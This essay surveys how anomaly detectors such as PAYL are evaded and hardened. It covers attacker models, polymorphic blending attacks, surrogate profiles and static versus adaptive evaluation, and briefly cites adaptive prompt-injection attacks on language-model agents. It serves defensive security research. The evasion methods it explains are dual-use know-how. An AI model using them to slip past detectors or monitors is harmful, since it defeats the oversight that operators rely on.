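# Hardening anomaly detectors against evasion: what attacker models contribute and what the experiments show

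## How anomaly detectors are evaded and how hardening is measured

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when new data deviate too far from them. Engineers use such detectors to look for network intrusions, fraudulent payments, failing machines and damaged products. In computer security, the main alternative is the signature detector, which compares incoming data with stored patterns of known attacks and so catches only those attacks. Fogla (2007), in *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Intrusion Detection Systems*, points out that an anomaly detector needs no knowledge of attacks, so it may catch new ones.

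If an anomaly detector flags whatever looks abnormal, an attack that looks normal gets through, and attackers can study normal data too. Hardening means changing a detector so that such evasion becomes rarer or harder. One proposal is to formally model what attackers want, know and can change, simulate them, and adjust the detector based on the results. Judging whether this works requires some agreement on what counts as success, because a detector can look hardened for reasons that have little to do with the defence.

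### From normal data to an alarm

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) assumes that normal data follow some probability distribution and defines an anomaly as a point where the density of that distribution is very low. The true density of network traffic or photographs is unknown, so the detector estimates it from training data, or estimates only the border of the region where normal data concentrate. The resulting description, called the normal profile, may be a table of byte frequencies, a sphere around the training points, or a neural network that has learnt to reconstruct normal inputs and reconstructs unusual ones badly.

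Each new item then receives an anomaly score, its measured distance from the profile. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the estimated density, so that improbable items score high. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false positive rate, which is the share of normal data that the detector wrongly flags. For a rate of 1%, the operator takes normal data that the detector did not train on, ranks their scores and puts the threshold at the 99th percentile. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, set thresholds this way for detectors of network attacks. When the test traffic came from later in the recordings than the training traffic, the actual false positive rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%, so the method gives the intended rate only as long as normal data does not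 change.

A false positive rate of one per cent on a million connections a day means ten thousand false alarms, so operators want low rates. A low rate requires a high threshold, which gives the attacker more room to evade detection. In Fogla's experiments with network detectors, the lower the accepted false positive rate, the smaller the attack that could get past them.

### Detectors that have seen attacks and detectors that have not

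In the strict sense, an anomaly detector is a one-class detector, which trains only on normal data. Much of the evidence on hardening, however, comes from two-class detectors, which learn to separate normal from malicious data using labelled examples of both. These are especially filters for spam, malicious PDF files and other malware. The evidence from them is useful, but it does not necessarily apply to one-class detectors.

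The two kinds of detector differ in how well they catch undisguised attacks. Zaro ran both on the same traffic at a 1% false positive rate. Two one-class detectors, an isolation forest (which scores a point by how easily random splits separate it from the rest) and an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input), caught on average only 10.5% and 4.6% of the attack traffic. A two-class random forest caught 76.2% of the traffic from attack families kept out of its training, although two neural two-class detectors caught only 25.8% and 22.8%. At that false positive rate, a one-class detector flags an attack only if it looks stranger than about 99% of normal traffic, which includes many odd but harmless connections. The low detection rates are not apparent from a popular summary figure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random normal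 item. It was 0.88 and 0.90 for the same two one-class detectors. Evasion hardly matters for a detector that already misses nine attacks in ten, so any claim about hardening should report the detection rate on undisguised attacks.

The two kinds of detector also differ in how they treat regions without training data. A two-class detector learns little about regions where it saw neither normal nor malicious examples. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) notes that the detector's decision function is nearly unconstrained there, so an altered attack may end up resembling neither class and may or may not pass. A one-class detector with a closed border around the normal data would flag such an attack. To evade it, an attack must resemble normal data, and how hard that is depends on how loosely the border fits that data. Simulated attacks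 can be added directly to the malicious class when retraining a two-class detector, but a one-class detector has no such class and needs some other way to use them.

### The attacker on paper

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters malicious activity at the time of use so that the trained detector accepts it as normal. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data earlier, so the detector learns a wrong profile. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* describes contaminated training data as a mixture in which a share η of the points are anomalies, and the larger η is, the more the learned boundary of normal data shifts to include them. A detector that keeps relearning from live traffic is vulnerable to both kinds of attack. They require different defences, and only evasion is covered here.

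An attacker model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the attacker gives up to make each change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a good reason to insist on one: without it, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

In evasion, the attacker tries to get a malicious item accepted. Biggio and colleagues add that a sensible attacker aims for a point well inside the normal region, because a small change to the threshold easily stops an attack that only just crosses the border. This refinement matters a great deal for evaluation.

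Attacker models differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) divides this knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, and marks each as fully or partly known. An attacker without access to the detector can often collect similar data, train a substitute model (a surrogate) and attack that. Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, since secrecy about the method rarely lasts. They allow a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

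What an attacker can change, and how much effort it takes, depends on the domain. Biggio and colleagues observe that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a PDF file, and that adding content may change several features at once. Zaro's simulated attacker could alter 42 of 82 traffic features, roughly those that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends, but could not alter the server's replies. Effort may be measured by the number of words altered in a spam message or the number of queries sent to the detector. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), queries account for most of the effort because a mail server can limit how many it answers.

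With these pieces in place the attacker's task becomes an optimisation problem. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, write it as

minimise c(x′, x) over x′, subject to g(x′) < 0.

Here x is the original attack as a list of feature values, x′ is the altered version, and c(x′, x) measures how hard it is for the attacker to change x into x′. The detector's decision function, g, is negative for everything the detector accepts. For an anomaly detector, g is the anomaly score minus the threshold, so the attacker looks for the easiest alteration that brings the score below the threshold. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, c can count the features that change. For measured quantities, c is usually a distance. It is the sum of the absolute changes if altering a few features heavily is easier for the attacker,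 or the straight-line distance if altering many features slightly is easier.

When g is linear, g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the vector of feature weights and b is a constant, the smallest change that evades detection can be calculated exactly. Under straight-line distance, the nearest evading point is just across the border from x, beyond x − g(x)w/‖w‖². The distance to the border is g(x)/‖w‖, so it is proportional to how far the attack's score exceeds the threshold. For curved functions, attackers typically follow the gradient of g downhill and may get stuck, so the change they find is only an upper bound on the smallest one needed.

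Attackers may not even need to see g. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) credits Lowd and Meek (2005) with first posing the problem of using few queries to find a point that evades detection and stays close to the attacker's intended one. It extends the problem to a family of classifiers that includes several common one-class detectors, such as those that draw a sphere around the normal data. For this family, the number of queries grows only polynomially.

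When an attacker works from a surrogate, a point that barely fools the surrogate will often fail against the real detector. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use a second version of the attacker's problem, in which the attacker fixes a budget c_max and pushes the surrogate's decision function as low as possible within it. Most evasion rates in the literature come from this version, while average costs come from the first, in which the attacker minimizes the cost of evasion.

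Both versions operate on feature values rather than on files or packets. A feature-space attack changes the detector's input values, and the new values may not match any working attack. A realizable attack is an altered file, program or traffic flow that still does its harm. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain that one can compute features from a program but usually cannot construct a program from a chosen set of features. A realizable attack must use changes the attacker can make, keep the program's function, look plausible to a human, and survive preprocessing such as the removal of dead code. Each change to the program also alters features the attacker did not intend to change.

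Zaro checked simulated flows against arithmetic identities that hold in all real traffic (bytes per second must equal bytes divided by duration, for example) and found that 74% to 93% of them broke at least one. Repairing the identities after every step left the attack about as strong as before. This is some evidence that the attack did not depend on breaking them, but even a repaired flow need not correspond to any real sequence of packets. For Android malware, Pierazzi and colleagues generated working apps that evaded both a two-class detector and its hardened version, typically in a few minutes per app. Realizable attacks can therefore be practical, and a low evasion rate under feature-space attacks does not establish how often they would succeed.

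### Three ways to harden

Adversarial retraining generates evasive attacks against the detector, adds them to its training data and trains it again. How well this works depends on how good the generated attacks are. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that a model trained against an attack that does not reliably find evasions will not resist stronger attacks.

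The defender can also include resistance to evasion as a criterion, alongside accuracy, when selecting features. Zhang and colleagues report earlier findings that a smaller feature set may be just as accurate on ordinary data but easier to evade, because the attacker has fewer features to change.

Finally, the defender can change the normal profile itself by tightening or reshaping its border, using several profiles that an attack must match at once, adding a secret random element, or describing the system's normal behaviour in more detail. Fogla discusses versions of all these changes and warns that they add computation or cause false alarms on normal behaviour missing from the training data.

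### What to measure

Researchers usually measure a detector by its false positive rate and its detection rate on a fixed test set. Fogla objects to relying on these measures because an active attacker changes the attacks that the detector faces. The evasion rate, the share of altered attacks that the detector misses, accounts for this if it is reported with a false positive rate and the attacker's budget. Zhang and colleagues hold the false positive rate at 1% and raise the budget step by step. A detector is more secure if its detection rate falls more slowly as the budget grows.

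The average cost of evasion is the solution to the least-cost problem, averaged over all attacks. Zhang and colleagues call it the hardness of evasion. For an email filter, it is the average minimum number of words a spammer has to change. This measure needs no budget, but an average can hide a group of attacks that evade the detector with almost no changes. Fogla uses a third measure for blending attacks, which disguise malicious traffic by matching the byte statistics of normal traffic. It is the total size the attack must reach before it passes, and a larger size means a more robust detector.

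All of these measures depend on how strong the tested attacks were. Because the attacks in a study are rarely the best possible ones, the measured evasion rate is a lower bound on the true rate, and the measured effort needed to evade is an upper bound on the true effort. Exact answers are possible in special cases. For two-class tree ensembles, Zaro solved the evasion problem with an integer program and certified that at least 99.8% of the attack flows tested had no evading version within a limit on changes that lets a typical feature roughly double. This guarantee covers only attackers who fit the attacker model.

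### A detector with two features

A hypothetical detector scores web requests on two features. In normal requests, the first feature deviates from its average by 0 to 2 units and the second by 0 to 20, with both deviations uniformly distributed and independent of each other. The anomaly score is the sum of the two deviations. For a threshold t between 20 and 22, the share of normal requests above it is (22 − t)²/80, so a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 21.1.

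Suppose an attack deviates by 30 on the first feature and not at all on the second. The attacker only has to reduce the 30 by 8.9 units, to 21.1, even though no normal request deviates by more than 2 on that feature. The threshold allows this much deviation because the second feature is noisy, but the attacker can use the whole allowance on the first. With the first feature alone, a threshold of 1.98 would give the same false positive rate, and the attacker would have to reduce the deviation by 28 units. Fogla describes this mechanism in real detectors, where byte sequences whose frequency fluctuates between normal packets force a higher threshold, and attacks that would otherwise be detected fall below it. His remedy for one-class detectors is to keep the features that vary least in normal data.

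Dropping the noisy feature makes the detector miss an attack that deviates by 30 on the second feature alone, which the original detector would catch. Dividing each deviation by its normal range is a less drastic fix and still raises the effort required for the first attack to 26.3 units, but it also misses the second attack.

The next example has ten attacks that deviate on the first feature only, by 25.5, 26.5 and so on up to 34.5, and each attacker has a budget of 10 units.

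| Detector | False positive rate | Threshold | Average cost of evasion | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1% | 21.1 | 8.9 | 60% |
| Both features | 10% | 19.0 | 11.0 | 40% |
| Both features | 20% | 17.0 | 13.0 | 20% |
| First feature only | 1% | 1.98 | 28.0 | 0% |

The first three rows describe the same detector. Between the first and the third, the evasion rate falls by two thirds and the average cost rises by almost half, only because the detector flags twenty times as many normal requests. Adversarial retraining can accidentally produce the same effect if the simulated attacks are so close to normal data that the detector learns to reject both. An evasion rate is therefore nearly uninformative without the false positive rate. The last row shows the desired result of a defence, less evasion at the same false positive rate.

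### Static and adaptive evaluation

A static evaluation tests the hardened detector with attacks built against the original one, while an adaptive evaluation uses new attacks built against the hardened detector by an attacker who knows the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attacker as one who acts after the defender has completely specified the defence and can then do anything the attacker model allows.

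Six of the ten attackers got past the original version of the imaginary detector. If they used no more of their budget than necessary, their attacks score just below 21.1. When the defender lowers the threshold to 19 and replays those six attacks, all of them fail, so evasion in the static evaluation drops from 60% to zero. But attackers who know about the new threshold and have the same budget of 10 units still get four attacks out of ten through. Replaying the old attacks against the detector that uses only the first feature also gives zero evasion, and there the adaptive figure is zero too. The static test therefore does not distinguish a marginal change from a real improvement.

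Real defences can also be weaker against attackers who adapt to them. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies a different kind of attack, membership inference, in which the attacker tries to work out which data a model trained on. One defence reduced the attacker's AUC to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing, but it rose to 0.694 once the attacker changed the statistic to suit the defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences of language-model agents that had looked strongest against fixed attacks let up to 50% of adaptive attacks succeed.

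Static tests are still common, partly because they are easy to run and let researchers compare defences on identical attacks. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) generates attacks against one surrogate network and transfers them to other network intrusion detectors. This is a reasonable way to learn which detectors share weaknesses, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by targeting each one directly. Fogla also tested hardened detectors with attacks made for the originals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) considered three attackers, from weakest to strongest: one unaware of the defence, one who knows the method, and one who also knows the trained parameters. Carlini and colleagues later described resistance to the unaware attacker as a bare minimum that does not suggest resistance to the others.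 Passing a static test is therefore little evidence of robustness, though failing one is informative because a detector that falls to old attacks will also fall to new ones.

An evaluation described as adaptive can still be inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they tested, which protected image and other classifiers, although nearly all had come with some adaptive evaluation. Those evaluations often reused an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defence. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, but each had to be tuned to its target, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this process cannot be automated. This is a problem for adversarial retraining in particular, which relies on an automated attacker and changes the detector in every round. An experiment that ends with the defender's last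 round of training, without a fresh attack on the final detector, is a static evaluation, however many simulated attacks were used in training.

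## A payload detector hardened with a formal model of blending attacks

In 2006 and 2007, a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology made an early attempt to harden an anomaly detector with a formal model of its attacker. Their test case was PAYL, a network detector that Wang and Stolfo had introduced in 2004. PAYL examines each packet's payload, which is the content it carries rather than the addressing information in its header. The group first built attacks that PAYL accepted as normal, then expressed the task of building them as a mathematical problem, and then tested several modified versions of the detector.

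### What PAYL measures

PAYL counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive bytes. The 1-gram version records how often each byte value occurs in normal packets, and the 2-gram version does the same for each pair of neighbouring bytes. PAYL learns a separate profile for every packet length and merges similar profiles at the end of training. It also flags packets whose length was rare or absent in the training data. The anomaly score of a packet P is

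score(P) = Σᵢ |f′(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| / (σ(xᵢ) + α).

Here f(xᵢ) is the average relative frequency of the n-gram xᵢ in normal packets, σ(xᵢ) is the standard deviation of that frequency, f′(xᵢ) is its frequency in P, and α is a constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by σ gives a difference between f and f′ more weight when the n-gram's frequency varies little across normal packets.

Even such simple statistics work well against polymorphic attacks, which encrypt or rewrite their code so that no two copies share a pattern that a signature detector could match. Normal web requests consist mostly of printable characters, unlike encrypted machine code. Fogla tested PAYL with attacks from CLET, a tool that adds padding to an attack to bring its byte frequencies closer to those of normal traffic. Depending on the packet length, the least suspicious of these attacks scored 355, 652 or 872 on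 the 1-gram model, well above the thresholds of 79 to 144 that gave a false positive rate of 1%.

### Blending into the profile

CLET pads the attack but does not choose its encoding to suit the profile. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues choose both the padding and the encoding so that the byte statistics of the whole packet match those of normal traffic. They assume a fairly strong attacker who knows which detector the target uses and how it learns, and who controls a machine that normally exchanges traffic with the target. The attacker does not know the detector's threshold but can estimate it from the false positive rates that operators usually accept.

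The attacker builds a surrogate for the real profile by running PAYL's learning algorithm on traffic from the controlled machine. In Fogla's experiments, the surrogate met PAYL's own criterion for ending training after only 8 to 14 packets for the 1-gram model and 18 to 40 for the 2-gram model.

The encoding replaces the bytes of the attack code with bytes that are common in normal traffic, and padding then corrects the frequencies that are still wrong. Since padding can add bytes but cannot remove any, the size of the finished packet depends on whichever byte is most overrepresented. Let a(x) be the share of byte x in the encoded attack and f(x) its share in normal traffic. Fogla proves that an exact match with the 1-gram profile requires a total length of at least δ times the length of the encoded attack, where

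δ = max over x of a(x)/f(x).

If one byte makes up 12% of the encoded attack but only 4% of normal traffic, for example, the packet must grow to three times its size before that byte's share falls to 4%. An attacker who only needs to get below the threshold can use much less padding. Still, the group measured robustness by the total size of the attack because more padding allows a closer match.

### The detector as an automaton

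The first blending attacks relied on methods specific to PAYL. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) wanted a description that would also cover other payload detectors, and chose the stochastic finite automaton, a set of states joined by transitions that each have a probability. For the 2-gram model, the state is the last byte read. A transition from byte a to byte b exists if the pair ab occurs in normal traffic, and its probability is the frequency of that pair. The 1-gram model has a single state with one loop for each byte value. Fogla and Lee show that such automata can also describe detectors with rules about which words may appear at which positions, and a detector that models the separate attributes of a web request.

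Each packet traces a path through the automaton, and the detector compares how often the path takes each transition with the normal probabilities. Suppose normal traffic contains only the bytes a and b, and the pairs ab, ba and bb make up 25%, 25% and 50% of all pairs. The string abbba contains one ab, two bb and one ba, so it matches the profile exactly and its distance is zero. The string abbab contains ab twice and the other two pairs once each, so with equal weights its distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The string aabba has the same distance with equal weights, but part of it comes from the pair aa, which never occurs in normal traffic. In PAYL such a pair has a standard deviation of zero and therefore the largest possible weight, so aabba would score higher than abbab.

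### Evasion as an optimisation problem

In this framework the attacker's main choice is a key k, which fixes how the attack code is encoded. The task is to

minimise Σₜ κₜ |pₜ − nₜ(k)/L| over k.

pₜ is the normal probability of transition t, nₜ(k) is the number of times the encoded attack takes it, κₜ is its weight, which for PAYL is 1/(σ + α), and L is the length of the path. The key must be reversible so that the target machine can recover the original code. It also travels in the packet, so its bytes count towards the distance.

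This is the attacker's problem with the packet length and number of packets fixed. Repeating the calculation with more packets shows how large the attack must be for every packet to fall below the threshold, and that size measures how hard the detector is to evade.

Some of the packet's bytes are fixed and left out of the optimisation, notably those that trigger the vulnerability and those that decode the rest. Fogla and Lee subtract the contribution of these bytes from the profile and match the key to the remainder. If the fixed bytes alone push the distance over the threshold, the blending attack is impossible with any key.

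### Hard to solve exactly, easy to solve well enough

Fogla and Lee prove that finding a suitable key is NP-complete in a simplified version of the problem, where the automaton has no probabilities and the encoded attack only has to avoid transitions that never occur in normal traffic. Checking a proposed key is quick, but a method that quickly found one in every case would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast general method.

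The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a blending attack. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true/false variables can satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause names three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has the value it specifies. In the translation, each variable becomes an attack byte with two possible encodings, one for true and one for false. Each clause becomes a section of the automaton with seven paths, one for each combination of values that satisfies it. The encoded attack can pass through the whole automaton only if its key corresponds to values that satisfy all the clauses. Fogla and Lee argue, less formally, that the problem stays hard if the attacker tolerates some forbidden transitions or must also match the probabilities.

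The theorem is less reassuring for the defender than it sounds. It concerns the worst case, and the automaton in the proof need not resemble one that PAYL would learn from web traffic. Strictly, the theorem also requires an alphabet that can grow without limit. Real bytes take only 256 values (the proof itself stops at 128 variables for this reason), so the number of possible substitution tables is huge but fixed. Most importantly, any key that brings the distance below the threshold is enough for the attacker, even if it isn't the best one, and the theorem does not rule out finding such a key in practice.

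Fogla and Lee found such keys easily. For the 1-gram model, they rewrote the problem as an integer linear program, which commercial solvers can handle. The solver took 6.5 seconds on average on a 2 GHz processor and came within 0.2% of the optimum. The greedy method from the group's earlier work did almost as well. For the 2-gram model, they used hill-climbing, which starts from a random key and improves it one position at a time, making random changes when it gets stuck. A run of 25,000 steps took about ten minutes and usually matched the profile better than the greedy method did, but for some short packets it stayed stuck at a poor solution.

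The type of encoding mattered more than computing time. The figures above are for substitution, in which the attacker chooses a replacement for each byte value separately. XOR encryption, which combines the code with a repeating key, gives less control over individual bytes. In packets of 418 and 730 bytes, it produced distances on the 1-gram model at least twice as large as substitution did. This doesn't help the defender, because attackers are free to use substitution instead.

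### How small an attack gets past PAYL

The experiments used about 4.7 million packets of web traffic to the group's own department and an attack on a flaw in Windows Media Services. The attack code was 558 bytes long before encoding. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fogla and Lee needed two packets of either 730 or 1,460 bytes to evade the 1-gram model, so the smallest attack that evaded it totaled 1,460 bytes. With 418-byte packets, they needed eight. The smallest attack that evaded the 2-gram model was 2,190 bytes, or three packets of 730.

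The 2-gram model made evasion only slightly harder. Blended attacks score higher on it because byte pairs carry some information about the order of bytes, but normal packets also score higher, which raises the threshold. At a packet length of 1,460 bytes, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate was 531 on the 2-gram model and 82 on the 1-gram model.

Fogla also varied the false positive rate. For packets of 730 bytes, with a separate encoding for each packet, the attack needed the following sizes:

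| False positive rate | 1-gram threshold | Attack size, 1-gram | 2-gram threshold | Attack size, 2-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.7 | 3,650 bytes | 467.6 | 3,650 bytes |
| 1% | 143.6 | 1,460 bytes | 625.5 | 2,190 bytes |
| 0.1% | 164.6 | 1,460 bytes | 670.5 | 2,190 bytes |
| 0.01% | 244.5 | 1,460 bytes | 805.0 | 1,460 bytes |

Raising the accepted false alarm rate from 1% to 10% forces the attacker to send two and a half times as much data to get past the 1-gram model. Even this increase may make no difference to the attacker, because the exploit needed about 10 kilobytes of data to work at all, and the attacker could make up any shortfall with normal packets. For this particular attack, a defence that raises the required size from 1,460 bytes to 5,000 or 8,000 has not made the attack any larger in practice. Attack size is still a reasonable way to compare detectors, but a larger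 required size does not always burden the attacker.

### Leaving transitions out of the distance

Fogla and Lee's hardening rule follows from the form of the distance. The rule leaves out transitions that add a lot to the distance of normal packets, and so raise the threshold, but that blending attacks match closely. These transitions behave like the noisy feature in the earlier two-feature example.

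To find them, the defender takes several known attacks, generates blending attacks from each, and calculates for every transition e

score(e) = (N(e) / A(e)) × q(e),

where N(e) is the share of the total distance of normal packets that comes from e, A(e) is the corresponding share for the blending attacks, and q(e) is the probability that e appears in a blending attack. The defender excludes the transitions with the highest scores and then lowers the threshold to restore the original false positive rate.

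In an invented example, one transition accounts for 50% of the normal distance and 10% of the attack distance, and appears in 80% of the attacks. Its score is (0.5/0.1) × 0.8 = 4. With a threshold of 100, an attack at distance 95 goes undetected. Removing the transition reduces the attack's distance by 10%, to 85.5. If the threshold falls in proportion to the normal distance, it drops to 50, and the detector catches the attack.

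The result depends mainly on the assumption about the threshold. The shares in the formula are totals over all normal packets, but the threshold depends only on the 1% with the highest scores. If those packets score high for reasons unrelated to the transition, excluding it barely lowers their scores. Suppose the threshold falls only to 96. An attack at distance 104, which the original detector caught, would then drop to 93.6 and go undetected. In this example, the rule helps only if the threshold falls by more than 10%.

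PAYL's scoring also limits how much a defender can achieve by excluding a single transition. The average deviation of a frequency from its mean never exceeds its standard deviation, so after PAYL divides by σ + α, each n-gram adds less than 1 on average to the score of the normal packets used for training. In Fogla's data, a tenth of normal packets scored above 61 on the 1-gram model, so the average normal score was above 6. No single byte value could therefore account for more than about a sixth of that average, let alone half, and a defender would probably have to exclude many at once to lower the threshold noticeably.

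An attacker who knows about the change can also adapt. Excluding a transition sets its weight κ to zero in the attacker's optimisation problem. The attacker can use the same solver and has fewer frequencies to match, but must reach a lower threshold. Fogla and Lee expect the hardened detector to catch new attacks with high probability if they take paths similar to those of the sampled attacks, but an attacker who optimises against the new distance has an incentive to take a different path. The net effect would have to be measured, but Fogla and Lee did not test the rule and left a more detailed analysis for later.

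### Why the thesis turned to low-variance features

In his thesis the following year, Fogla considers using simulated attacks more drastically, by deleting the transitions that blending attacks take most often. PAYL would then treat any use of those transitions as abnormal, whereas it ignores excluded ones.

Fogla rejects deleting transitions for two reasons. First, many normal packets may take the deleted transitions, so false positives would rise. This is likely, since a blending attack succeeds by using transitions that are common in normal traffic. Second, attackers who learn which transitions are missing can generate new attacks that avoid them. He concludes that if attacks and normal packets overlap in the automaton model, the designer should replace it with a model that captures more of the protocol's meaning. Such a model needs a detailed specification of every application on the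 network.

When the model is good enough to keep, Fogla prefers the low-variance features mentioned earlier, which the defender can find from normal data alone. Principal component analysis, the usual technique, combines the original features into new, uncorrelated ones and keeps those that vary most. This makes sense when the data include both normal and attack packets and the large variations reflect the difference between them. In normal data alone, large variations reflect only differences among normal packets. A combination that hardly varies is more useful because any departure from its usual value is suspicious.

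Suppose opening and closing brackets each make up 0 to 4% of a normal packet, but always in nearly equal numbers. A detector that drops noisy bytes would lose both, even though the difference between their frequencies is almost always close to zero. An attack with 3% opening and 1% closing brackets is within the normal range for each character, but its difference of two percentage points stands out. To find such combinations, Fogla applies the Karhunen-Loève transform. He calculates the correlation matrix of the n-gram frequencies in normal traffic and keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

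Fogla also considers adding simulated blending attacks to the data and choosing features that separate them from normal packets. These features should work against attacks built from the same exploits and attack code, but he warns that they may not help against other attacks and could make the detector worse. He used the attacker model only to find the weakness and generate attacks for testing, and chose the detector's new features without reference to any simulated attack.

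### Testing five modified detectors

Fogla compared the original PAYL with five modified versions, in both 1-gram and 2-gram form:

- Feature extraction keeps the fifth of the transformed features that vary least.
- Basic feature selection uses a random half of the n-grams seen in training.
- Transformed feature selection applies the transform, removes the features with very high variance and uses a random half of the rest.
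- Feature merging puts n-grams into random groups of fixed size and replaces each group with its least variable combination.
- Data sampling divides the payload into sections and monitors one at random.

The last four are randomised, on the reasoning that an attacker who doesn't know which features the detector uses must guess or match all the possibilities. Fogla repeated each ten times and averaged the results.

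The test attacks were the Windows Media Services attack and two attacks on Microsoft's web server, one based on the Code Red worm. All used packets of 1,460 bytes, the length that had worked best for blending. The simulated attacker learnt the normal profile from traffic at one of five hosts or local networks, and Fogla averaged the results over all five. Fogla trained each detector on one day of traffic and tested it on the other six, rotating the days for cross-validation. Fogla again measured attack size at a given false positive rate, up to a limit of 30,000 bytes.

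All the versions still caught every conventional polymorphic attack for these three exploits. Fogla found that feature extraction, transformed selection and merging made the 1-gram model considerably more robust against blending attacks, and they also improved the 2-gram model. Basic selection and data sampling brought only moderate gains and could sometimes lower robustness, because they discard features or data that might have revealed the attack.

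The running times below are in seconds per 100,000 packets, on a 2.4 GHz machine with 2 GB of memory.

| Version of PAYL | Favours low variance | Random | Robustness of 1-gram version | Time, 1-gram | Time, 2-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no | baseline | 6.33 | 786.1 |
| Feature extraction | yes | no | considerable gain | 13.70 | 1,225 |
| Basic feature selection | no | yes | moderate gain, possible loss | 4.75 | 500 |
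| Transformed feature selection | yes | yes | considerable gain | 12.67 | 1,183.6 |
| Feature merging | yes | yes | considerable gain | 4.63 | 172 |
| Data sampling | no | yes | moderate gain, possible loss | 6.21 | 597.6 |

Feature extraction roughly doubles the running time of the 1-gram model and increases that of the 2-gram model by more than half, because the detector must multiply the frequencies of every packet by a matrix of eigenvectors. Merging also transforms the features, but it leaves so few of them that the detector runs faster than the original. The 2-gram model, which originally processes only about 127 packets a second, becomes more than four times as fast.

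Fogla's results suggest that favouring low-variance features matters more than randomisation, although he concludes that randomisation appears to be the best strategy considering both robustness and speed. The three methods that worked well all favour low-variance features, and one of them involves no randomness. The two that rely on randomness alone did worst. Merging may well be the best of the five methods, but probably because it finds stable combinations with little computation. The averages also make the randomised methods look somewhat better than they are, since an operator who deploys one gets a single draw, which may be a bad one.

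### Attacks built for a different detector

These results come from a static evaluation, since all the blending attacks targeted the original PAYL. Fogla explains that the attacker learns from far fewer packets than the detector does, so the low-variance features the attacker calculates differ significantly from the real ones. Attacks built with the improved algorithm matched the real profile worse than attacks built for the original PAYL, so he reported results for the latter. This is better than the usual static test, in which nobody tries an attack on the new defence, because Fogla compared two attacks and reported the more dangerous one.

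The reason is also mathematically plausible. A sample of 14 packets can vary in at most 13 independent directions. The attacker's traffic in the earlier experiments contained more than 80 different byte values, so a sample of that size would make more than 70 combinations look constant, most of them by accident. An attacker who matched these accidental patterns would be wasting effort.

But the samples are small because of how this attacker was simulated, and a real attacker can collect more traffic. In the earlier experiments, a single day contained 249 packets of 1,460 bytes, and the attacker needed only 14 of them to satisfy the stopping rule for the 1-gram model. Two hundred packets would give a much better estimate of which combinations are stable. Fogla also notes that an attacker can use more data to build a better profile. One adaptive attack did worse with little data, but that is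 weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do, especially since Fogla gives no figures for the comparison.

The attacker can also try to evade the detector without estimating the new features. In the 1-gram versions with feature extraction, selection or merging, every feature is a weighted sum of byte frequencies. If a packet's byte frequencies all equal the normal averages, it therefore has an average value on every feature, whichever features the detector uses, and its distance from the profile is zero. The formula for δ gives the packet size at which padding can achieve this. Errors in the estimated averages and abnormal bytes in the fixed parts of the attack can still expose it. Apart from these, the modifications can make the attacker send more data, but they cannot make evasion impossible.

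Fogla generated the test attacks for the 2-gram model with the earlier greedy method, although hill-climbing had matched the profile more closely in most of the group's experiments. The attack sizes he measured for the 2-gram versions may therefore be well above the true minimum.

The static design is most limiting for the randomised detectors. They are supposed to benefit from the attacker not knowing the random choice, but an attack aimed at the original PAYL makes no use of such knowledge, so the experiment does not measure how much secrecy helps. Fogla estimates that an attacker who guesses among X profiles succeeds with probability around 1/X, if the profiles use at least partly independent features. A random half of the byte frequencies does not meet this condition, because an attacker who has matched all the frequencies has matched every possible half.

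## Several profiles or a secret profile: McPAD and Anagram

The blending attacks on PAYL had to match only one profile, and the attacker could estimate it by watching ordinary traffic. McPAD makes blending harder by checking each packet against several profiles at once. Anagram keeps part of its test secret, so the attacker does not know exactly what to match.

### Matching several profiles at once

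*Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-Based Anomaly Detection* (Perdisci, Gu and Lee, 2006) proposed replacing PAYL's single profile with a group of one-class support vector machines, each of which learns a boundary around most of the normal training data. McPAD (2009) works the same way.

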